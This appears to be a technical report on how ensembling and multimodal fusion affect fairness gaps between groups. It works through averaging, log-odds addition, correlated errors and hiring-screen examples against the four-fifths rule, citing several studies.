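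| Model | Fairness (higher is better) | Volatility (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.441 | 0.163 |
| Bagging | 0.363 | 0.079 |
| Boosting | 0.407 | 0.065 |
| Voting | 0.322 | 0.063 |
| Stacking | 0.424 | 0.189 |

Every type of ensemble was slightly less fair on average than a single model, and all except stacking were more stable. The rescaled numbers can't be converted back into selection-rate ratios, so it is hard to say how much the loss of fairness would matter to an employer. The stability is useful because a single model that passes an audit on one sample is more likely to fail on the next than a more stable ensemble is.

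Feffer and colleagues also combined models that had each been trained with a method to reduce bias. A vote of four such models scored 0.408 for fairness, against 0.865 for a single one. The comparison favours the single model because they picked the best one for each dataset, while the vote included all four methods. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a vote among debiased models will be as fair as its best member.

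### Disagreement within each group

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of metric. Ko et al. and Claucich et al. compared accuracies, whereas Schweighofer et al. compared selection rates and error rates. In the FairFace age task, women would count as benefiting if judged by accuracy, because their false-positive rate fell, but not if judged by true-positive rate. The two teams that used CheXpert also trained their models on different samples to predict different things. Claucich et al. saw the gap between the sexes reverse, while Schweighofer et al. found almost no change.

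The more general explanation is that ensemble members disagree more about some groups than others. Ko and colleagues measured this with churn, the share of test cases on which two networks give different answers. For ResNet18 on CIFAR100, churn was 7.8% in the ten best classes and 39.9% in the ten worst. The networks made different mistakes on the worst classes, so combining them could remove many of those mistakes. The order of the training examples was the main source of this variation.

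Schweighofer and colleagues used a measure that works on probabilities, called predictive diversity:

predictive diversity = log(average probability given to the correct answer) − average of log(probability given to the correct answer)

If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct answer, their diversity is log(0.7) minus the average of log(0.9) and log(0.5), or 0.04. If both assign it 0.7, their diversity is zero. In the real tasks studied, gaps between groups changed significantly where the groups differed substantially in diversity and changed little where the difference was small.

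They then created such a difference on purpose. Each input was a pair of clothing pictures, and the task was to tell T-shirts from shirts. One artificial group had the same picture twice, while the other had two different pictures of the same type of garment, so networks could learn to rely on either picture or on both. The networks disagreed more about the group with two different pictures, and only that group gained from ensembling. In a further test, they replaced the second picture with random noise and gradually blended a real one back in. Diversity and the gap both grew as they included more of the real picture.

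The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Ensembling narrows the gap between groups when the models disagree more about the worse-served group, as they did in Ko and colleagues' photographs, and can widen it when they disagree more about the better-served group. A group can also do badly because all the models make the same mistakes on it, and averaging then corrects few of them.

Disagreement is also fairly easy to check, because measuring churn and ambiguity doesn't require the correct answers, as measuring predictive diversity does. A developer who knows which group each case belongs to can therefore see where an ensemble could change outcomes before collecting any labels. The developer still needs labelled data to tell whether those changes make the decisions more or less accurate, since a vote can produce a wrong decision when only a minority of the models are correct.

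Where ensembling had widened a gap between groups, Schweighofer and colleagues could bring it back to the level of a single network by setting a separate decision threshold for each group, without losing the ensemble's extra accuracy. This works well because an ensemble's probabilities match real frequencies more closely than a single network's do, so small changes in the threshold have predictable effects. The method requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and images often don't come with that information.

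### When fair members make a fair ensemble

In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) looked for a condition under which a majority vote preserves the fairness of its member models. They focused on recall in medical imaging. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is here the share of sick patients that a model detects.

For each sick patient in a group, let W be the share of members that miss the disease. The ensemble is competent for that group if, for every t from 0 up to one half:

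P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

When t is 0, this means the vote detects at least half of the group's sick patients. Higher values of t leave out the most lopsided votes and apply the same test to the closer ones. For example, with 21 members and t = 0.4, patients missed by 9 or 10 members must be at least as common as those missed by 11 or 12.

If the ensemble is competent for a group, the vote's recall for that group is at least as high as the average member's. For example, if every member detects at least 70% of sick patients in every group, an ensemble that is competent for every group does too.

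Averaging preserves equality between groups much less reliably, because it can improve recall more for one group than for another. In its simplest form, the paper's bound allows the recall gap to grow by up to the rate at which two members disagree, measured in the group where they disagree most. Rystrøm and colleagues consider such a gap less worrying than most, because it arises when some groups exceed the minimum rather than when any group falls below it.

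They also prove that an ensemble whose members err independently is competent if every member's recall is above 50% in every group. The table shows what independence would imply for a vote of 21 members that all have the same recall:

| Recall of each member | Recall of the vote |
|---|---|
| 40% | 17% |
| 55% | 68% |
| 65% | 92% |

Groups at 55% and 65% both gain, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 24. A group at 40% loses more than half of its detections. Models in a real ensemble make many of the same errors, so the actual changes would be smaller. Some ensembles can also improve accuracy that starts below 50%. In Ko and colleagues' test, accuracy for blond men rose from below 10%, perhaps because the ensemble averaged probabilities, which lets a few high-confidence predictions outweigh several low-confidence ones.

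Small samples make the 50% standard harder to verify. A model can meet it on the validation data, which developers use to tune the model, but miss it on new patients. With 40 sick patients from the smallest group in each of the validation and test sets, the paper's formula requires a validation recall of about 68% for 95% confidence that test recall will exceed 50%. Rystrøm and colleagues used 70%.

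Their ensemble has 21 members that share one pretrained image network. Each member trains on a different part of the data and uses the rest to enforce the fairness constraint. To score each method, they found its best accuracy at minimum recalls from 50% to 100% and averaged those accuracies. On Fitzpatrick17k, a skin-disease collection with very few patients in its darkest skin group, their ensemble scored 67.7%, compared with 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble and 51.3% for a single model. On HAM10000, a skin-cancer collection, the scores were closer, at 71.1%, 69.8% and 65.7% respectively.

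Results for equality were less consistent, as the theory predicts. Compared with a single model under the same kind of constraint, the ensemble had a smaller fairness violation on HAM10000 (6.7 points against 8.2) but a larger one on Fitzpatrick17k (5.7 against 4.8).

### From ensemble members to modalities

A late-fusion system that averages a biography score and a photograph score resembles an ensemble of two models, but its members differ because they receive different inputs. Members of a deep ensemble normally receive the same input and differ through chance in training, so on average they have the same bias. A biography model and a photograph model can have quite different biases, even in opposite directions. Averaging them can therefore offset a bias that twenty copies of the biography model would all share, or introduce a bias that the biography model did not have.

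If two copies of a photograph model disagree, the photograph is probably a borderline case for that design. But a biography model and a photograph model can disagree even when both are confident, because one applicant can have an impressive biography and an unflattering picture. Retraining either model many times would not remove that disagreement.

Developers can add members to an ensemble almost without limit, but most multimodal systems have only two or three modalities. The effects on groups can still matter with so few, because Schweighofer and colleagues found that the largest change in fairness came from adding the first extra network, and Rystrøm and colleagues saw no consistent trend between 3 and 21 members. A system with two modalities has no majority to follow when they disagree. If the biography model accepts an applicant and the photograph model does not, the outcome depends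 on the weights and the threshold. As the example with opposite halves of women showed, that choice alone can determine whether the system accepts all of a group or none of it.

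## What do the pooling rules predict for a fused text-image classifier?

The rules for pooling studies and ensembles lead to three predictions about a system that fuses a text score with an image score. They cover averaging the scores, adding the evidence, and comparing the gap with the spread of scores. This report calculates the predictions from standard formulas; they are not published findings. As before, T, P and F are the text, photograph and fused gaps, and a positive gap favours men.

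### Averaging the scores

Suppose a late-fusion screen puts a weight of w on every applicant's biography score and 1 − w on the photograph score, with w between 0 and 1. Averaging the fused scores of men and of women, then subtracting, gives:

F = w × T + (1 − w) × P

This is the formula for the pooled bias of several studies, with gaps in place of biases. It has no term for error correlation, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are correlated. A pair of models that make the same mistakes will therefore produce the same fused gap as a pair that err independently, as long as the individual gaps are the same in both pairs.

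As with pooled studies, the average can't be more skewed than its most skewed component, so averaging never amplifies a score gap. If both models favour men, the fused gap falls between their two gaps. The fused gap can be smaller than both only if the models' gaps have opposite signs and, with equal weights, the larger is less than three times the smaller.

The fused gap also depends on the weights. In the earlier screen with gaps of +6 and −4, a 40% weight on the biography makes the fused gap zero. A developer could find that weight by trial and error without improving either model.

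The prediction assumes that everyone gets the same weights, which a gated system doesn't guarantee. If a system with fixed weights amplifies the score gap, that is a sign of an error in the audit, such as measuring the unimodal and fused gaps on different applicants.

### Adding the evidence

Averaging is common in late fusion, but it can be a poor way to combine evidence. In *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021) combined an ordinary camera with a thermal camera to detect people and other objects. In one of their examples, the ordinary camera's model is 80% confident that a person is present and the thermal model is 70% confident. Averaging gives 75%, which is lower than the first model's confidence alone, even though the second model agrees with it.

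Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a different answer:

1. Convert each probability to odds. 80% is 4 to 1, and 70% is 2.33 to 1.
2. Multiply the odds and divide by the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing any evidence. If a person was as likely as not, the prior odds are 1 and the result is 9.33 to 1.
3. Convert back to a probability, which is 90%.

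Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

fused log-odds = text log-odds + photograph log-odds − prior log-odds

Subtracting the prior log-odds from each model's log-odds gives its log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly its evidence favours one answer. The rule adds these ratios to the prior log-odds, so the prior is counted once. It is correct if the modalities are conditionally independent given the true label. For the hiring screen, this means that within each group, qualified and unqualified, knowing an applicant's biography doesn't help predict what the photograph will show.

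If the prior is the same for everyone, it drops out of the difference between groups. The gaps in average log-odds then add:

F = T + P

Two gaps with the same sign always amplify. If the gap in favour of men is 0.4 in the biography model and 0.3 in the photograph model, the fused gap is 0.7. These gaps correspond to odds advantages of 1.5, 1.35 and 2 times. Gaps with opposite signs offset each other, and they cancel if the larger is less than twice the smaller.

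The gaps add whether or not the modalities are independent. Independence only determines whether adding them is correct, and gender itself can break it. Take the earlier example of 100 men, 60 of them qualified, and 100 women, 30 of them qualified. Suppose a biography model and a photograph model both recognise gender perfectly and learn nothing else. Each gives every man a 60% chance of being qualified and every woman a 30% chance, which is the best either can do. The two models have only one piece of evidence between them, but the rule counts it twice:

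| | Each model | Averaged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| Women | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| Gap | 30 points | 30 points | 55 points |

Chen and colleagues found that adding worked well even for detectors that were not strictly independent, while averaging did worse than the single-camera detectors. They measured how well the systems found objects, though, and a rule can improve overall accuracy while counting the evidence about gender twice.

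### Comparing the gap with the spread

Averaging and adding can select the same people even when they produce different scores. If a screen averages the two log-odds instead of adding them, every fused score halves, apart from a constant, and nobody's rank changes. A screen that takes the top 10% will therefore choose the same applicants either way. With a fixed cut-off, the two rules can give different results. At 85%, for instance, the system with two cameras would report a person if it added the evidence but not if it averaged the probabilities.

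When a screen selects by rank, what matters is the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, give a formula that personnel psychologists have used since 1997. It applies to two scores with equal spread and equal weight:

fused standardised gap = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ √(2 + 2r)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the standardised gaps of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the scores. If r is zero and the two gaps are equal, the fused gap is √2 times as large, an increase of 41%. Averaging leaves the raw gap unchanged, but the independent variation partly averages out, so the spread within each group narrows to 71% of its former size. The same thing happened to the forty biased studies. A positive correlation makes the increase smaller.

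The increase can push a screen over a legal threshold. Suppose the biography and photograph scores are independent and normally distributed, each has a standardised gap of 0.10 in favour of men, and the screen selects 10% of men.

1. The cut-off that selects 10% of men is 1.28 standard deviations above the men's average.
2. For either score alone, the women's average is 0.10 standard deviations lower, so the cut-off is 1.38 above it. About 8.4% of women pass, and the selection-rate ratio is 0.84.
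3. For the fused score, the standardised gap is 0.14 and the cut-off is 1.42 above the women's average. About 7.7% of women pass, and the ratio is 0.77.

From 1,000 men and 1,000 women, either model alone selects 100 men and 84 women, while the fused screen selects 100 men and 77 women. The fused screen therefore fails the four-fifths rule even though each model passes it, and an employer who approved the two models separately would have missed the problem.

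The effect depends on how selective the screen is:

| Share of men selected | Ratio for either modality alone | Ratio for the fused score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.89 |

If the two gaps are equal and the scores are independent, fusion multiplies the gap by at most √2. If the standard deviation is 20 points for the biography scores and 5 points for the photograph scores, the biographies dominate the average and the fused gap is only 0.12.

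A single round of hiring would rarely reveal such a change. Sackett and colleagues describe a case with 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority group, and 30 hires. Even if both groups have the same average score, the ratio falls below 0.8 by chance in 24% of samples. With a standardised gap of 0.2, it falls below 0.8 in 53%. Telling a true ratio of 0.84 from one of 0.77 would take a much larger pool of applicants.

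Under the formula, combining a test that has a standardised gap of 1.0 with an uncorrelated test that has no gap gives a standardised gap of 0.71. Sackett and colleagues report that many of their colleagues expect 0.5, which would be right for raw gaps if the tests had equal spreads. Adding a second, third and fourth uncorrelated test with no gap reduces the standardised gap to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* (1997) similarly reports that combining a high-gap ability measure with low-gap predictors made the group difference substantially smaller, but most combinations still failed the four-fifths rule. Giving a photograph model with no gap 50% of the weight would therefore reduce a biography model's standardised gap by less than half.

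### How often each result should occur

Suppose an auditor tests many fused systems on many tasks. The text and photograph gaps vary from task to task around an average of zero. They follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the direction of one gives no information about the direction of the other. With equal weights, the expected results are:

| What the auditor measures | Fused gap | Amplification | Cancellation | Intermediate |
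|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap after averaging | (T + P) ÷ 2 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Log-odds gap after adding | T + P | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Standardised gap, independent scores of equal spread | (T + P) ÷ √2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The percentages come from plotting each task as a point, with the text gap on the horizontal axis and the photograph gap on the vertical axis. Under these assumptions the points form a round cloud, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. Doubling both gaps doubles the fused gap, so a point's distance from the centre doesn't affect its category. Each category is therefore a set of wedges, and its percentage of the tasks is the percentage of the full 360 degrees that its wedges cover.

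When the system averages scores, cancellation requires the two gaps to have opposite signs and the larger to be less than three times the size of the smaller. This condition covers a 53-degree wedge in each of the two opposite-sign quadrants, for a total of 106 degrees, or 30% of the circle. When the system adds log-odds, the larger gap must be less than twice the size of the smaller, so each wedge narrows to 37 degrees and the two together cover 20% of the circle. Under this rule, amplification fills both quadrants where the signs agree.

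For standardised gaps, the limit is a ratio of 2.4. If the larger gap is less than 2.4 times the smaller, the gaps amplify when they have the same sign and cancel when they have opposite signs. On a plot of one gap against the other, these cases fill a 45-degree wedge in the middle of each quadrant. Intermediate results lie on either side of the wedge, near the axes, where one modality is so much more skewed than the other that it largely determines the outcome.

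The results don't depend heavily on the gaps having the same spread. If text gaps are typically twice as large as photograph gaps, cancellation falls to 26%, 17% and 21% in the three rows, and amplification of the standardised gap falls to 21%. The results depend more on the assumption about direction. If both modalities always favour the same group, cancellation disappears and the amplification rates become 0%, 100% and 50%. Models trained on the same penalised ratings may well come close to this case.

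### When the model learns its own weights

An early-fusion model learns whatever combination of its inputs best fits the training labels, and that combination need not be an average. If the labels are biased, reproducing the bias improves the fit.

Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove how much of the bias gets through. They measure bias by changing the signs of gender in an application, such as the name and pronouns, and recording how much the score changes. For a model that fits its labels as well as its inputs allow, and labels whose bias depends only on gender:

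model's bias = bias when trained on true labels + label bias × how strongly the inputs reveal gender

The last term is the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. It is 0 if altering the application reveals nothing about the applicant's gender and 1 if it completely switches the apparent gender.

They tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same average amount. The model received the application documents as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text). Altering the signs of gender moved the estimated probability by 91 percentage points, so the model inherited about 91% of the label bias. A shift of one point in each direction creates a label bias of 2 points, of which the model inherits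 1.8. The model had favoured women by 0.67 points when trained on the original scores, so the net bias is about 1.2 points towards men. With a shift of 2.5 points, almost no women remained in the top 20%.

A similar calculation shows what a second modality adds. Suppose past raters deducted 10 points from every woman, and half the applicants are women. The competencies in each application contain all the available information about merit and none about gender. A model can infer gender correctly from the biography 80% of the time and from the photograph 90% of the time, with independent errors, and neither contains any other useful information. The best-fitting model deducts 10 points multiplied by the probability that the applicant is a woman. For the biography model, this probability averages 68% for women and 32% for men, so it deducts an average of 3.6 points more from women than from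 men.

| Inputs | Score gap | Change in squared error against the labels | Change in squared error against true merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competencies only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With biography | 3.6 | −9.0 | +9.0 |
| With photograph | 6.4 | −16.0 | +16.0 |
| With both | 7.0 | −17.5 | +17.5 |

The raw score gap is larger with both modalities than with either alone, an amplification that a fixed average can't produce. The combined gap is still smaller than the 10-point gap in the labels, as in screen A earlier. The last two columns mirror each other because all the model learns from the extra inputs is whom to penalise. A developer who has only the labels would see each added input as an improvement.

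Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, observed this pattern in an earlier version of FairCVtest that had no biographies. They trained three models on penalised scores. The model that used only competencies scored men and women similarly. A second model also received features from the photograph, and its score distributions for men and women had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.171, where zero means identical distributions. A third received gender directly, and its divergence was 0.452. Models with larger gaps between men and women had lower error against the penalised scores.

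The later version of the test shows that removing information about gender can undo much of the effect. Peña and colleagues trained a model on the penalised scores after removing gender cues from the biographies and suppressing gender and ethnicity information in the face features. The selection-rate ratio for gender was 0.89, compared with 0.37 when the cues were present. The same approach worked less well for ethnicity, partly because the competencies themselves weakly indicated ethnicity.

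Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the same mechanism on real data. In the training data for the disadvantaged group, they changed some or all of the positive labels to negative, then measured the true-positive rate gap on data with the original labels. They also trained a model to predict group membership from the inputs and recorded its AUC. This is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of their eight comparisons show the range:

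| Data | Groups | AUC for group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | Men and women | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Adult (income) | Men and women | 0.935 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| German (credit) | Over 25, and 25 or under | 0.794 | 7 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Folktables (employment) | White and other | 0.682 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

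The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. A comparison within a dataset is a better test. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features that best predicted group membership, the label bias had less effect. None of these models combined modalities, but adding a photograph to a biography is the reverse of removing such features.

Real biographies and photographs may also contain useful information, so an extra modality won't always make predictions of merit worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, derive a condition under which it does. Leaving out an input gives better predictions of the true outcome if the input has a linear effect on the prediction and, among cases alike on all the other inputs, is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome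 in the other.

Their example is a model that predicts crime from arrests. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offenses, because police there catch a larger share. That person is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood as an input improves predictions of arrest but can worsen predictions of crime. Checking the condition requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which an employer with only past ratings lacks.

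Extra inputs can also shrink a gap. Islev and colleagues' model favoured women by 0.67 points on the original scores. They think this happened because the embeddings had missed something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, so the model used signs of gender instead. They then scored every application on 396 criteria chosen with the admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. Adding these criteria to the embeddings almost eliminated the bias. But when the labels were biased, the model with both sets of inputs fitted those labels better than a model with the criteria alone and predicted the true scores less accurately.

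A learned model can therefore depart from the first prediction in either direction. It can amplify a score gap by combining clues to gender. It can also cancel a gap, even when both unimodal gaps favour the same group, if each modality supplies information the other lacks. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how the labels are biased as well as the sizes of the unimodal gaps.

### A simulation that doesn't test the predictions

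*More is Less?* (Drissi, 2024) does report how often each result occurs. Its abstract gives 22% amplification, 11% "mitigation" (cancellation) and 67% "neutral" (intermediate results). The categories of people, such as religions and nationalities, come from MMBias, a real dataset of 3,500 images and 350 phrases for studying stereotypes in models that combine vision and language.

The bias scores, however, are simulated. Drissi sampled the text and image scores at random, then calculated each fused score as a weighted combination of the two plus random noise. The reported scores are all positive, so they can't cancel each other out. If the weights add up to one, the weighted combination must lie between the text and image scores. Every result would then be neutral without the noise, so all the amplification and mitigation must come from the noise.

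This also explains the paper's finding that amplification occurs when text and image biases are similar in size. Suppose the weights are equal and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the text and image scores are 0.05 apart, the noise pushes the fused score outside their range 62% of the time. If they are 0.40 apart, this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The results section lists 4 cases of amplification (22%), 1 of mitigation (6%) and 13 neutral (72%). It also mentions French people and people with hearing disabilities, who are not among the 14 groups in the paper's description of the dataset. The abstract's 67% happens to be close to the 70% of intermediate results expected for averaged scores, but that 70% depends on gaps that favour different groups half the time, and the simulated scores have no direction.

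## How do correlated errors change the prediction?

Most of the predictions for a fused classifier assumed two kinds of independence. Within each group, biography scores were independent of photograph scores, and across tasks, the direction of the text gap was independent of the direction of the photograph gap. Real systems probably violate both assumptions, and each violation affects the fused gap differently.

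Error correlation measures how much two models err on the same cases within a group. If the biography and photograph models both overrate certain women and both underrate certain others, their errors are correlated, even if women's average score is right. This correlation can differ between groups, for example if the models make the same mistakes about men but different mistakes about women. Bias correlation measures how much the two models' gaps favour the same group, and an auditor can see it only across many tasks or systems.

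Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured shared errors and shared bias in 15 language models that answered 529 estimation questions. Different models' errors on the same question correlated at 0.59, and all 15 models overestimated on average. This shared overestimate has a separate effect from the correlation, which doesn't depend on the models' average errors. Pooling the models left the average bias at full size, whereas independent biases would have shrunk to about a quarter of that.

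### Errors on the same cases

Suppose the biography and photograph models have the same score gap, b, and the same standard deviation within each group, σ. Let ρ be the correlation between their scores within each group. The earlier formula for the fused standardised gap then becomes:

standardised gap = b ÷ (σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2))

The denominator is the spread of the averaged scores. The table continues the earlier hiring example, in which each model has a standardised gap of 0.10 and the screen selects 10% of men:

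| ρ | Spread of averaged score | Standardised gap | Women selected | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71σ | 0.141 | 7.7% | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.77σ | 0.129 | 7.9% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.87σ | 0.115 | 8.1% | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.95σ | 0.105 | 8.3% | 0.83 |
| 1 | σ | 0.100 | 8.4% | 0.84 |

The fused screen fails the four-fifths rule only if ρ is below about 0.31. To pass, it must select at least 8% of women, so the cut-off can be at most 1.405 standard deviations above the women's average. The cut-off is 1.282 standard deviations above the men's average, so the standardised gap between the two averages can be at most about 0.124. The formula gives that gap when ρ is about 0.31.

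Correlation also changes how often amplification and cancellation should occur. With independent scores, the standardised gap should amplify in 25% of tasks and cancel in 25%. At ρ = 0.5, the same calculation gives 10% for amplification and 28% for cancellation.

Correlation also limits the accuracy gained from averaging, which comes from the same narrowing of the spread, so this isn't a reason to prefer correlated models. In infectious-disease forecasting, *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that an ensemble achieved a 34% improvement, whereas unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have achieved 97%. Developers don't always measure the correlation. *Ben-Misandry* (2026), which averages two encoders to detect hate speech against men in Bengali, uses the variance formula to explain why the pair might beat either one, but assumes that ρ is below 1 and leaves measuring it to future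 work.

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between scores, and it equals the error correlation only if everyone in a group is equally qualified. Otherwise, both scores also rise with merit. If merit accounts for 30% of the variance in each score and the errors are independent, the scores correlate at 0.3. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.65. Two models that measure merit reasonably well will therefore rarely have a ρ near zero, so the 41% increase in the standardised gap is close to a worst case.

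### A proxy counted twice

When log-odds are added, correlation does harm instead. The earlier double-counting example used models that recognised gender itself, but a proxy for gender can have the same effect. Suppose some applicants belong to a rowing club, mention it in their biographies and wear the club blazer in their photographs. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified. Membership is more common among the qualified (40%) than the unqualified (20%), so it is weak evidence of merit. It is also far more common among men (50%) than women (10%).

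A biography model that notices only the club gives members odds of 2 to 1 and non-members odds of 0.75 to 1. A photograph model that notices only the blazer gives the same odds. Adding their log-odds treats the club and the blazer as separate facts:

| | Either model alone | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 67% | 80% |
| Non-members | 43% | 36% |
| Average for men | 55% | 58% |
| Average for women | 45% | 40% |
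| Gap | 10 points | 18 points |

The 10-point gap is already an error because men and women are equally qualified, and counting club membership twice nearly doubles the gap. A screen with a fixed cut-off of 75% would accept nobody on either model's score alone, but it would accept every club member on the added score, or half of the men and a tenth of the women.

Most cases fall between full overlap and none. If the two scores are normally distributed, equally informative and equally spread, the correct rule divides the summed evidence by 1 + ρ:

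fused log-odds − prior log-odds = (text log-likelihood ratio + photograph log-likelihood ratio) ÷ (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation among applicants with the same true label. The rule adds the evidence from the two models when ρ = 0 and averages it when ρ = 1. The earlier gaps in log-odds were 0.4 for the biography model and 0.3 for the photograph model. Plain addition gives a fused gap of 0.7 whatever the correlation, but the correct gap is 0.47 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.39 at ρ = 0.8. Once ρ passes 0.75, the correct fused gap is smaller than the biography model's gap of 0.4, so the amplification comes entirely from double counting.

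A developer can avoid the problem by learning the weights from labelled data, which lets the weights account for the overlap. But the result then depends on the labels again, and they may contain a penalty of their own.

### Gaps that favour the same group

Now let the gaps themselves be correlated across tasks. If they follow normal distributions centred on zero, with a correlation of r, the chance that both favour the same group is:

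P(same direction) = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

At r = 0.5, this is two in three. The table extends the earlier percentages, again assuming that the text and photograph gaps have the same spread across tasks:

| r | Both gaps favour the same group | Cancellation after averaging scores | Cancellation after adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 45% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 12% |
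| 0.8 | 80% | 11% | 7% |

The second column is also the amplification rate for systems that add log-odds. For averaged scores, bias correlation only turns cancellations into intermediate results.

The formula understates agreement if gaps don't centre on zero. Suppose text gaps and photograph gaps both average one standard deviation in favour of men. Each then favours men in 84% of tasks, and the two agree in 73% of tasks even at r = 0. The 15 models that all overestimated are an example of this.

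The value of r matters to someone who has to guess before measuring, such as a buyer who hopes adding photographs will offset a biased text model. An auditor examining a single system doesn't need r, because they can measure the two gaps and see whether they agree.

### When errors overlap more in one group

Suppose a biography classifier and a photograph classifier each recommend 20% of men and 20% of women for interview. For women, the recommendations are independent, so they overlap on 4% of applicants. For men, they overlap on 16%. The employer has to choose a rule for combining them:

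| | Each classifier | Interview if either recommends | Interview if both recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Men | 20% | 24% | 16% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Neither classifier has a gap between men and women, but the screen fails the four-fifths rule whether it combines them with an "either" rule or a "both" rule. The gap is 12 points in each case, favouring women under one combining rule and men under the other. The gaps are equal and opposite because the "either" rate is 20 + 20 minus the overlap, and the "both" rate is the overlap.

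Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied this problem in general in *Fairness Under Composition*. In one of their examples, everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of acceptance. In the second group, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of the first group get at least one acceptance, compared with 87.5% of the second. The two decisions are independent for each person, but in the second group the same people tend to succeed both times. If two acceptances are required, the second group has the higher success rate, 62.5% compared with 56.25%.

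Dwork and Ilvento don't regard this gap as clearly unfair, because applying twice has brought every individual's chances closer together. Their main definition of fairness requires that similar individuals have similar chances. Combining decisions can also violate this requirement. Two people with a 10% and a 20% chance at each of two colleges have a 19% and a 36% chance of getting into at least one, so a difference of 10 points becomes 17. If their chances at each college are instead 60% and 70%, the difference shrinks to 7 points. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the components alone can't establish whether a system is fair or unfair.

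Averaged scores have the same weakness. Suppose both models give men and women the same average score and the same standard deviation, σ, so that each model alone selects equal shares at any cut-off. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, the averaged scores have a standard deviation of 0.95σ for men and 0.77σ for women. A cut-off that selects 10% of men then selects 5.8% of women, a ratio of 0.58. Men and women still have the same average fused score, as the averaging formula predicts, so an auditor who checked only average scores would find nothing wrong. If the cut-off were below the average, women would be selected at a higher rate than men.

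Measuring such a difference requires accounting for error rates, because groups with more errors also have more overlapping errors. Two models that each err on 20% of men and 40% of women will both be wrong on 4% of men and 16% of women if their errors are independent. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that common measures of error diversity in ensembles of language models were similarly confounded with the members' accuracy. An auditor should therefore compare each group's overlap with the overlap expected by chance given that group's error rates.

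### Gaps that exist only in the combination

A pair of modalities can also contain information that neither has alone. Suppose a moderation system screens posts from two communities. In both, half of the captions and half of the pictures are cheerful, and the rest are gloomy. The caption matches the picture's mood in 80% of posts in community A, but in only 40% in community B, where people like ironic captions. A model that flags every mismatch as mockery will flag 20% of A's posts and 60% of B's.

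A text-only model that flags gloomy captions and a picture-only model that flags gloomy pictures both show no gap between the communities. The 40-point gap comes from how the communities pair captions with pictures. No weighted average of the unimodal gaps could predict it, because both are zero.

Information theory calls this synergy. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use a method called partial information decomposition to measure it. The method splits what two modalities reveal about a label into four parts, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds:

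total information = redundancy + information unique to text + information unique to images + synergy

Redundancy is the information about the label that both modalities provide. To calculate synergy, the method finds the pairing of texts and images that is least informative about the label while preserving each modality's own relationship to it. The method then subtracts the information in that pairing from the actual total. In the moderation example, with equal numbers of posts, caption and picture together provide 0.12 bits of information about which community a post comes from, all of it synergy.

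Synergy is common in some tasks. In MUStARD, a set of sitcom clips labelled for sarcasm, Liang and colleagues attribute 0.30 of 0.46 bits to synergy. They also found that a model that adds up the contributions of each modality averaged 0.09 bits of synergy, compared with 0.33 for tensor fusion, which multiplies every feature of one modality by every feature of the other. Two other methods that multiply features averaged only 0.12 and 0.14. Simple late fusion is therefore less exposed to this kind of gap, but it is also worse at recognising sarcasm. The sizes of these estimates are unreliable, because on artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy the two estimators gave only 0.14 and 0.15, although both correctly ranked synergy as the largest part.

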